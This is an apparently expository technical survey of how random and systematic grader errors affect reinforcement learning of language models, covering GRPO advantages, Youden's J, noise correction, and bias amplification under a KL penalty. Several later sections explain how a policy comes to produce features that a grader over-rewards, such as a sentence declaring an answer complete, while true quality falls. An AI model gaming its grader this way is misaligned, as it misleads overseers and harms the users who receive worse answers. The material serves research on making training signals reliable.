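# Random and systematic grader errors in reinforcement learning from rubric and verifier rewards

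## How a grader's verdicts become a training signal, and two ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of many large language models. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A run produces far more answers than people could mark by hand, so a program marks them. The program makes mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but if the mistakes follow some recognisable feature of the answers, the model can learn to produce that feature more often, which leads to more mistakes.

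Researchers call the model in training the policy. The grader is whatever assigns the reward: a fixed rule, a suite of software tests, a reward model trained on human preferences, or a language model with written marking instructions. Papers often call it a "verifier" or "judge". In mathematics and programming, the grader can compare a final answer with an answer key or run the code. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Medical advice and essays can't be checked this way. For such tasks, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model against rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt. A second language model decides whether the response meets each criterion.

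### The training loop

At each step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The responses differ because a language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. The grader scores every response, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy so that responses scoring above the average for their prompt become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used algorithm of this type, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and sampled 64 responses per question. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16, and some experiments use only four.

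With a rubric, the score is usually the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Suppose the prompt asks how to descale a kettle. The rubric has an essential criterion, "gives a ratio of vinegar to water" (weight 1.0), an important one, "tells the reader to unplug the kettle first and rinse it twice afterwards" (0.7), and an optional one, "mentions citric acid as an alternative" (0.3). Gunjal and colleagues used these weights for the same three labels. A response that gives the ratio and mentions citric acid, but leaves out the unplugging and rinsing, earns 1.3 out of 2.0, a reward of 0.65. If the grader wrongly marks the important criterion as met, the reward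 rises to 1.

A mathematics problem with one right answer fits the same formula, with a single criterion of weight 1. Rubrics can also list things to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which a response earns the weight of such a criterion if it avoids the listed thing. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which did somewhat better in their tests. The weighted sum is still the default, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

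GRPO turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of a group of $G$ responses into group-relative advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the basic form of the algorithm, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage. Because the algorithm doesn't identify which part of a response earned the reward, it reinforces the opening phrase and the layout along with the sound reasoning.

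The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. One estimates it by drawing responses from the current policy, taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability under the starting model, and averaging the results. The estimate is zero if the two models are identical and about 2.3 if responses have typically become ten times as likely. The original GRPO subtracts a small multiple of the KL divergence from the training objective to keep the policy near its starting point, though the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* omit this penalty. The penalty restrains all movement, whether towards better answers or towards answers that fool the grader. Researchers also use the KL divergence to measure how hard a policy has been optimizing, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws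 for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

### One wrong verdict in a group of four

A model gives four responses, A to D, to a problem with a single right answer, and only A is right. A perfect grader returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, which have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. If the grader mistakenly accepts B as well, the mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5.

| Response | Truly right? | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with the mistake | Advantage |
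|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | no | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The grader misjudges only B, but all four updates change. B now becomes more likely instead of less. A still becomes more likely, but its push shrinks by about two fifths because it is no longer the only response rewarded. C and D, which the grader rightly marked wrong both times, are pushed down almost twice as strongly as before. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives +1.5 and −0.5 before the mistake and ±0.87 after it, but does not change the sign of any update.

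After the mistake, the update favours whatever A and B share and C and D lack. If the grader accepted B by accident, its mistakes will favour different features in different groups, and their effects tend to cancel over many groups. If it accepted B because B opens with a confident phrase, its mistake in the next group will favour the same phrase again.

If the grader had wrongly rejected A, all four rewards and advantages would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt. But if a group has two right answers and the grader rejects one, that answer gets a negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely.

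Rubric rewards are fractions, so one wrong verdict on a minor criterion changes the reward only slightly, but dividing by the standard deviation can turn that small change into a large advantage. Suppose four kettle answers all deserve 0.50 and the grader wrongly credits one of them with the citric acid criterion. The rewards are then 0.65, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. The wrongly credited answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in the example above, and the other three get −0.58 each. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, so a small error in the reward has only a small effect on the advantages.

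### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when the grader gives credit for a criterion the response doesn't meet. For example, it marks "unplug the kettle first and rinse it twice" as met when the response only mentions rinsing. A false negative occurs when the grader marks a criterion as not met even though the response meets it, as when it rejects "half vinegar, half water" because the response doesn't write the proportions as a ratio such as 1:1.

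The false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria (or wrong answers) that the grader credits, and the false negative rate is the share of met criteria (or correct answers) that it rejects. Published figures do not always follow these definitions. For GPT-4o-mini as a grader on medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with a panel of stronger models, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so each is a share of all verdicts, and the false positive rate as defined here must be higher than 10.3%.

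Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, note that rules that match answers against a key tend to reject correct answers in unexpected notation, while language models tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a comparison on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. There are exceptions, such as a reward model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

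### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish between random and systematic grader errors. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is correct, the chance of a mistake does not depend on the prompt or on anything else in the response. It is systematic if that chance does depend on such a property, for instance the format, a keyword or a nearly correct answer.

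A random error occurs if, for example, one call in twenty to the grading model times out and the software records "not met". A good kettle answer can lose credit this way regardless of its content, and the policy can do nothing to avoid it. A grader that credits the unplug-and-rinse criterion whenever the word "rinse" appears makes a systematic error. Gupta and Joshi define a systematic false positive as exploitable when the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Many kettle answers will contain the word "rinse" from the start. A grader that wrongly credits every answer in Finnish also makes a systematic error, but a policy that never writes in Finnish will not trigger it.

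*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of error into one equation, in which the grader's score is the true reward, plus a bias term that depends on the response, plus noise. Averaging many scores reduces the noise but not the bias.

Grading the same items several times gives a rough idea of how much of a grader's error is random. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged each of 100 criteria five times. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 2% of the criteria when a strong model had written the rubrics, and on 9% when a weaker model had. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), five runs of the same grader were unanimous on 99.2% of items. One language model in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was less consistent, repeating its own verdict on only 71 of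 82 items. But a grader that almost always repeats its verdicts can still disagree with better graders much more often than it disagrees with itself, and rerunning it will not expose those mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same problem in essay marking, where the models' scores were stable but biased in a direction that differed by model.

Even the changes in a grader's verdict between runs are not strictly random. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also covers a grader that outputs a probability for each criterion. That grader's verdict changed between runs only where the probability averaged within 0.1 of one half, so the changes depended on whether the response was borderline. Purely random error is best seen as an idealisation that some real errors approximate.

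An average error rate can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. For example, two graders might each wrongly credit 10% of the kettle answers that fail the unplug-and-rinse criterion at the start of training. The coin-flip grader credits failing answers at random, while the headings grader credits every failing answer that has bold headings, which 10% of them do. An audit of the starting policy's answers would find the same error rate for both. If the policy later puts bold headings in 80% of its failing answers, the headings grader will wrongly credit 80% of them, while the coin-flip grader will still credit 10%. To tell the graders apart beforehand, the auditor would have to look at which answers they wrongly credit.

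### Proxy and gold

During training, the policy optimizes the proxy reward, which comes from the training grader. To check whether the policy has improved, researchers have a more trusted source score the same responses. Its verdicts, called gold labels, are kept out of training. Gold labels can be exact in an arithmetic experiment, but for medical answers they are usually the opinions of stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three such models, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth. The panel's members score about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders, roughly the same as human graders score with one another.

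Someone also has to decide what the gold label should measure. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the designer wanted valid reasoning as well as the right answer. Rubrics raise the same difficulty. The kettle rubric does not mention bleach, so a grader that applies it correctly takes no points off an answer that recommends bleach as a further option. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the rubric and measure it separately from the grader's mistakes, because a more accurate grader would not remove it.

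### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how these errors affect training. The first is theoretical derivation from stated assumptions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the grader by its two error rates alone and summarise them as Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Such a derivation cannot establish that a real grader's errors are independent of the response. The second is injection experiments, in which researchers add errors of their own design to a reliable grader's verdicts so that they know what caused any change in training. Egashira and colleagues found effects ranging from a delay to a plateau or a collapse, but they used a simple arithmetic task and artificial errors. The third is studies of natural graders, such as that of Mahmoud and colleagues, which train a policy against an ordinary grader and check the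 results with a better one. These studies capture errors that occur in practice, but the better grader is also fallible and may make some of the same errors as the training grader. The fourth is measurement of the grader's error rates on the policy's own responses during training, which is the most direct way to see a systematic error spreading. Such measurements are scarce, and Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for graders come from a fixed set of responses.

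## Theory: why independent errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects the chance of a mistake. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1, where a perfect grader would give 1 and 0. The gap narrows from 1 to 0.7, but training still favours right answers because their average reward is higher.

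### From error rates to a weaker signal

Write $a$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the false negative rate. Let $r^*$ be the reward a perfect grader would give, either 0 or 1, and $r$ the reward the policy actually receives. If errors depend only on $r^*$, the average of $r$ is $a$ for a wrong answer and $1-b$ for a right one. A single line covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=a+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

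Cai and colleagues prove this for language model training. Since $1-b$ is the true positive rate, the factor $J$ is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J differs from accuracy. If 90% of the policy's answers are wrong, a grader that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a J of 0, because it treats right and wrong answers alike. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500 give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the language model.

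The algorithm uses only the difference between each reward and the group average. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's answer to a prompt is wrong. Right answers receive an average reward of $a+J$ and wrong answers receive $a$, so the average for the prompt is $a+J(1-p)$. Subtracting it cancels $a$ and leaves $Jp$ for right answers and $-J(1-p)$ for wrong ones. A perfect grader would give $p$ and $-(1-p)$, so the errors only multiply both numbers by $J$. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the same holds for the whole gradient, meaning the average direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's parameters. When rewards are only centred on the group mean, the gradient keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by exactly $J$.

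Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the errors change that too. The gradient then shrinks by

$$J\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under a perfect grader and $\tilde\sigma$ the one under the noisy grader. With the error rates of 10% and 20% above, J is 0.7. On a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, the shrinkage works out at 0.70. On a prompt it gets right one time in ten it is 0.56, and at one time in fifty, 0.31. On a hard prompt a perfect grader's rewards are nearly all 0, so dividing by their small spread gives the rare right answer a very large advantage. False positives widen the spread and take much of that boost away.

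These results describe the average over many groups, and they rest on two assumptions that Cai and colleagues state. The error rates must not vary with the prompt or the response, and, given whether a response is right, the grader's error must be independent of how the policy produced it. The first assumption is slightly stricter than necessary. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates differ between prompts, so each prompt has its own J. The policy then learns faster from some prompts than from others, but it doesn't learn the wrong thing on any of them as long as every J is above zero.

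### A model of the whole run

*Rate or Fate?* extends this result from a single update to the course of training. Rad and colleagues group the policy's possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring "modes", such as different solution methods. The simplest version has only two modes, good and bad, and $p$ is again the probability of a bad one. A single adjustable number, the logit $z$, controls this probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

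The derivation has three steps.

1. Sampling a bad response moves $z$ by its advantage times $1-p$, and sampling a good one moves it by its advantage times $-p$. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives an average push on $z$ of $p(1-p)$ times the average advantage of bad responses minus that of good ones.
2. From the formulas above, that difference in advantages is $-J/\sigma(p)$. Here $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward and $q=1-b-Jp$ is its mean.
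3. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much.

Multiplying these together, with $\eta$ for the learning rate, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the probability of a bad response falls towards 0, however noisy the grader is. If J is zero, the probability doesn't change systematically. If J is negative, the policy unlearns and the probability rises towards 1. The equation resembles the ones biologists use for natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread through a population.

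Rad and colleagues therefore summarize the effect as "rate, not fate". With a J of 0.5, they estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress. This estimate is exact only in a special case. If the grader misjudges 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the equation gives a factor of 2 when the policy is right half the time, but about 3 when it is right 10% or 90% of the time.

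False negatives slow the end of training further. The share of bad responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the grader makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it makes any. When almost every answer is right, a grader without false negatives gives almost every answer a 1, and the small spread in grades magnifies the penalty on the few wrong answers. False negatives keep the spread wide, so the penalty isn't magnified.

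The policy also stops changing on a prompt that it always or never answers correctly. If it never produces a right answer, it will not learn one, even from a perfect grader, because the update has no right answer to reinforce.

The full model has many good and many bad modes. When J is positive, the most common good mode displaces the other good ones, while the bad modes become more equal as they shrink. Neither effect changes the direction of $p$. But the model assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept every bad mode. If the grader accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than others, its average J no longer determines the outcome.

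### The test on Python coding

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems with test suites, and treated the suites' verdicts as correct. They flipped verdicts at random to reach chosen false positive and false negative rates. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and trained for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

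| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

As predicted, accuracy rose in every setting where J was positive, barely changed where J was zero, and collapsed where J was negative. The model still learned something when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs.

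The speeds fit the theory less well. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper attributes this to the $1/t$ and $1/t^2$ rates, but those rates favour the grader with only false positives, which did worse. They also apply late in learning, and these runs were at the start. The equation explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the grader with only false negatives should give about 52% of the clean learning speed and the grader with only false positives about 23%, because false positives on the many wrong programs widen the spread of rewards.

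The same calculation gives about 52% for the grader with a J of 0.7, yet training with that grader gained 5.8 points, compared with 3.2 for training with the grader that had only false negatives. The small group size is one likely reason, because the equation describes the average over very large groups. If every problem were equally hard, a grader that rejects 70% of correct programs would give all eight responses a 0 in about 73% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The grader with a J of 0.7 would give all eight a 0 in about 6% of groups.

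The largest discrepancy is the collapse at J = −0.1. The equation predicts a push in the wrong direction only about a fifteenth as strong as the push in the right direction under clean rewards, but accuracy fell almost to zero within the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the model wrote more programs that exceeded the length limit as it got worse. The software gave these programs a reward of zero regardless of merit, which would lower the effective J further. The experiment therefore supports the theory's boundary at J = 0 better than its predictions of how fast accuracy changes.

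*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) adds a test in which the grader's errors were not deliberately introduced. The researchers trained three families of models against weak test suites that accept some wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average, so J is above zero. As the theory predicts, the share of false positives did not grow in any family. It fell in one family but stayed flat in the other two, even in a run twice as long, although the theory predicts that it should eventually fall to zero. The paper leaves open whether the share in those two families is not falling at all or is falling too slowly to detect.

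### When slower becomes worse

The "rate, not fate" result applies to training that continues indefinitely. Real runs stop, so with a fixed computing budget, slower learning means lower final accuracy. In the coding experiment, every noisy run with a positive J finished below the clean one. The noisy runs' curves were consistent with reaching the same level later, but Rad and colleagues say that two passes through the data are too few to tell whether they would.

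A KL penalty makes the loss permanent, because training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting model balances the push from the reward. Random errors weaken the push and leave the pull unchanged, so the balance point lies closer to the start. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, GRPO with a noisy grader still improves on the starting model but converges to a strictly lower success rate than with a perfect grader, however long it runs. In their analysis the success rate $s$ settles where

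$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}\right)$$

with $s_0$ the success rate of the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. (This leaves out a small constant that they add for numerical stability.) Take a prompt that the starting model gets right 30% of the time, and a deliberately heavy penalty weight of 2. The formula gives a final success rate of about 54% with a perfect grader and 41% with a J of 0.5 from equal error rates. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own equation. Once they add the penalty, the share of bad responses stops somewhere between zero and its starting value.

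Apart from the effect on $\tilde\sigma$, only the ratio of J to $\beta$ matters in this formula. Someone who knows the grader is noisy could therefore recover much of the loss by reducing the penalty, but a smaller penalty would also restrain systematic errors less.

The theory also assumes that J stays above zero. Its equation still holds at each moment if the error rates change with the policy, but if the grader's J drops below zero halfway through a run, learning reverses from that point on.

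### Averaging over the criteria of a rubric

A rubric score combines many verdicts, which can reduce the noise. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and the grader gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The noise in a single verdict then has a calculated standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}=0.4$. For the average of all ten verdicts, it is $0.4/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.13.

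How much this helps depends on how many criteria the responses differ on. Each verdict has a J of 0.6. With a single pass-or-fail criterion, a right and a wrong answer differ by 0.6 on average, one and a half times the noise. On the ten-point rubric, a response that meets every criterion also beats one that meets none by an average of 0.6, nearly five times the noise. But two responses that differ on one criterion are only 0.06 apart on average, half the noise. The rubric gives the clearer comparison only when the responses differ on more than about three of the ten criteria. Towards the end of training, when most responses meet most criteria, many pairs will differ on too few.

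The saving shrinks if the errors share a cause. A call to the grading model may time out and leave every criterion marked "not met". Or the grader may misread the central claim of a response and then misjudge every criterion that touches on it. If any two of the $k$ verdicts have errors with correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average becomes

$$0.4\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

For ten criteria, this gives 0.21 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.4 at a correlation of 1, where ten criteria are no better than one.

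In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) applied the same formula to the average of a checker's verdicts on several answers to the same problem. Xin sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within each group of eight. The eight verdicts therefore carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from near zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin acknowledges that part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others. The result also cannot be applied directly to rubrics, because Xin measured correlation across responses rather than criteria. If the errors on ten criteria were equally correlated, their average would have noise of about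 0.30, and most of the noise reduction from averaging would be lost.

Adding more graders may not restore independence. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine leading language models acting as judges provides about as much information as two independent votes.

### Unequal error rates change the weights

Random errors can also change what the policy learns to do. A grader is rarely equally good at every criterion. If criterion $k$ has false positive rate $a_k$ and its own Youden's J, $J_k$, the expected rubric score is

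$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(a_k+J_k\,c_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is now the true verdict. The terms in $a_k$ are the same for every response and cancel in the group comparison. What remains is a rubric in which each criterion has an effective weight of $w_kJ_k$.

Suppose the rubric gives equal weight to format and factual accuracy, and the grader judges format with a J of 0.95 and accuracy with a J of 0.4. The effective weights are then about 2.4 to 1 in favour of format. Even if the designer gave accuracy twice the weight of format, the effective weights would be 0.8 for accuracy and 0.95 for format. A well-formatted response with wrong facts would on average score higher than an accurate one in the wrong format, the opposite of what the designer wanted.

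A response that meets every criterion still gets the highest expected score, as long as every $J_k$ is positive. So if the criteria are compatible and training runs long enough, the policy should eventually learn to meet them all, with format learned first. The distortion lasts if training stops early or if criteria conflict, as when a length limit forces a choice between thorough explanation and tidy presentation.

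This case does not fit neatly into the categories of random and systematic error. The error in each verdict is random given the truth about that criterion, but the error in the total score depends on which criteria the response meets, so it is not random. An audit would reveal this problem if it reported a separate error rate for each criterion, but not if it reported only one rate for the whole rubric.

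### Undoing the errors by arithmetic

If the error rates are known, the formula at the start of this section can be solved for the true reward. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on classifiers trained with faulty labels. For rewards of 0 and 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

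With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, the correction turns an observed 1 into about 1.29 and an observed 0 into about −0.14. A right answer receives the higher value 80% of the time and the lower value 20% of the time, so its average corrected reward is exactly 1. The average for a wrong answer is exactly 0.

The correction restores the average reward but not the information lost to grader errors. Dividing by J increases the noise along with the signal. If both error rates are 10%, the corrected reward for a given answer has a standard deviation of 0.375. At 45% each, J is only 0.1, the two corrected values are 5.5 and −4.5, and the standard deviation is about 5, although the average rewards for right and wrong answers still differ by only 1. Wang and colleagues show that the variance has an upper bound proportional to $1/J^2$. Their bound on the number of samples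 a simple learning algorithm needs also grows with $1/J^2$, which is about 11 when J is 0.3 and 100 when J is 0.1.

They extend the method to rewards with more than two levels by using a confusion matrix, a table of how often the grader turns each true score into each observed one. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix undoes the errors on average. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out, for a generalised version of the scheme, that errors across several levels can change which policy is best. For example, a grader that often confuses top marks with bottom marks may give mediocre responses the highest average. Yes-or-no verdicts with a positive J do not carry this risk.

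Applying the correction directly to the rewards has no effect in GRPO. The correction subtracts $a$ from every reward in the group and divides by the same positive J, and GRPO cancels both steps when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both noticed this. El Mansouri and colleagues either drop the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation instead. In their tests, the correction improved accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 points.

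Cai and colleagues also propose a version that avoids dividing by J by weighting each response by its observed reward minus the grader's true positive rate. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong answers an average weight of $-J$, so the expected update points in the correct direction, and a higher learning rate can make up for its smaller size. This version requires an estimate of only the false negative rate.

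Estimating the rates takes labelled examples, and the number needed for a given relative precision also grows as $1/J^2$. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of a mathematics dataset, about 1,500 problems, and made wrong answers by altering the numbers in half of the correct ones. By their bound, an estimate of J from this sample could be off by about 18% for one of the reward models they tested and 24% for the other. A policy's real mistakes also differ from altered numbers, so the false positive rate on them may be different. If the grader's errors depend on the content of a response, the formula corrects only the average, as Cai and colleagues note, and the part that varies with the content stays in the reward.

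## Theory: why consistent errors grow under optimization

Suppose a grader adds 0.3 to the reward of every answer that ends with a sentence declaring the answer complete. The sentence doesn't affect the answer's quality, and 1% of the starting policy's answers contain it. Random errors only narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. This error also creates a gap between answers with the sentence and answers without it, so training makes answers with the sentence more common.

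### The covariance identity

In an idealized version of policy-gradient training, the probability $\pi(y)$ of each response grows in proportion to its advantage:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\,\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response has some feature and 0 if it does not, and let $F$ be the share of responses that have it. Multiplying both sides by $f(y)$ and summing over all responses gives

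$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\mathbb{E}[f\,r]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Cov}(f,r)$$

A feature spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Biologists know this identity as part of the Price equation. For a yes-or-no feature present in a fraction $F$ of responses, the covariance is $F(1-F)$ times the difference in average reward between responses with the feature and responses without it.

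To see what each kind of error does, write the reward as $r=a+J\,r^*+b(y)+\varepsilon$. The first two terms are the average effect of random errors from the previous section, $b(y)$ is a bias that depends on the response, and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise that averages zero for every response. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f,r)=J\operatorname{Cov}(f,r^*)+\operatorname{Cov}(f,b)$$

The noise cancels because its average is the same with and without the feature, but the bias stays in the equation at every step.

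For the closing sentence, the covariance starts at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. When half the answers contain the sentence, it is 0.075, about 25 times as large. Growth is therefore slow at first, and the rise from 1% to 10% of answers takes more than half the time needed to reach 50%. A feature that the policy never produces has zero covariance and doesn't grow.

A feature can also become more common when the grader doesn't over-reward it, if right answers contain it more often than wrong ones. A rise in its frequency therefore doesn't prove a grader error.

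### From 1% to 80% under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the idealized dynamics would carry the closing sentence to 100%. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call this an exponential tilting of the starting distribution. If the rest of the reward is unrelated to the feature, an overpayment of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

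If $\delta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.05$, optimization multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by $e^{\delta/\beta}=e^{6}$, or about 403. The final odds are about 4 to 1, so 80% of answers end with the sentence. The average excess reward per answer rises from 0.003 to 0.24, while true quality does not change.

An auditor who checked 100 of the starting policy's answers would expect to find one with the sentence, but would have a 37% chance of finding none. An error of 0.003 in the average reward would look negligible next to ordinary noise.

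The outcome depends steeply on the penalty $\beta$. Doubling it to 0.1 reduces the share of answers containing the sentence to 17%, while lowering it to 0.03 raises the share to 99.6%. At a penalty of 0.1, a method of checking one's work that truly adds 0.3 to quality and appears in 1% of starting answers would also end up in just 17% of answers.

Very small biases matter when several responses tie for the highest reward, as all correct solutions to a mathematics problem do. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a tiny error in the reward can then break the tie and switch the optimal policy abruptly from one response to another. Xu proves that entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, removes the jump but reduces the reward somewhat. The KL penalty in the formula above has a similar effect. At $\beta=0.05$, a reward that is 0.01 too high multiplies the odds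 of a response by only 1.2, but this factor grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

### Features that do harm

Suppose the closing sentence lowers true quality, perhaps because it replaces a useful warning. If the grader's score fully reflects this loss, the policy responds to the excess reward minus the loss. The table applies the same formula to a feature that starts at 1% and earns an excess reward of 0.3.

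| True cost | Net premium | Final share, β = 0.05 | Change in true quality | Final share, β = 0.02 | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 80% | 0 | over 99.9% | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.2 | 36% | −0.035 | 99.6% | −0.099 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 7% | −0.012 | 60% | −0.118 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1% | +0.003 | under 0.1% | +0.004 |

The policy adopts the feature whenever the grader's excess reward for it is greater than the resulting loss in quality. Features that reduce quality moderately do the most damage, because the policy doesn't adopt those that reduce it a lot, and those that reduce it slightly do little harm. Loosening the penalty lets the policy adopt features that reduce quality more.

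If the grader's score reflects none of the cost, the net premium stays at 0.3 however harmful the feature is. At $\beta=0.05$ the feature still appears in 80% of answers, so a cost of 0.4 lowers average quality by about 0.32.

Random errors can make a bias more harmful. Suppose a grader wrongly adds 0.3 to the reward for a feature that lowers true quality by 0.4. Without random errors, the feature changes the reward by −0.1, so training would eliminate it. A grader with a J of 0.5 registers on average only half of any true loss in quality, so it subtracts just 0.2. If the bias stays at 0.3, the feature now raises the reward by 0.1, and training makes it more common.

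### Fresh errors and fixed errors

The noise $\varepsilon$ changes each time the grader marks a response, so a grader that nearly always repeats its verdicts has little noise. Its mistakes can still look random to an auditor, because the wrongly graded responses may have nothing obvious in common. But these errors are fixed for each response. They are systematic by the definition used here because they depend on the response, even though no simple property predicts them.

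The covariance identity also applies to a single response, if the feature is defined as being that response. Errors drawn fresh at each grading average out over repeated gradings, so they don't move the response's probability in any lasting direction, whereas a fixed error adds the same undeserved reward each time the policy produces the response.

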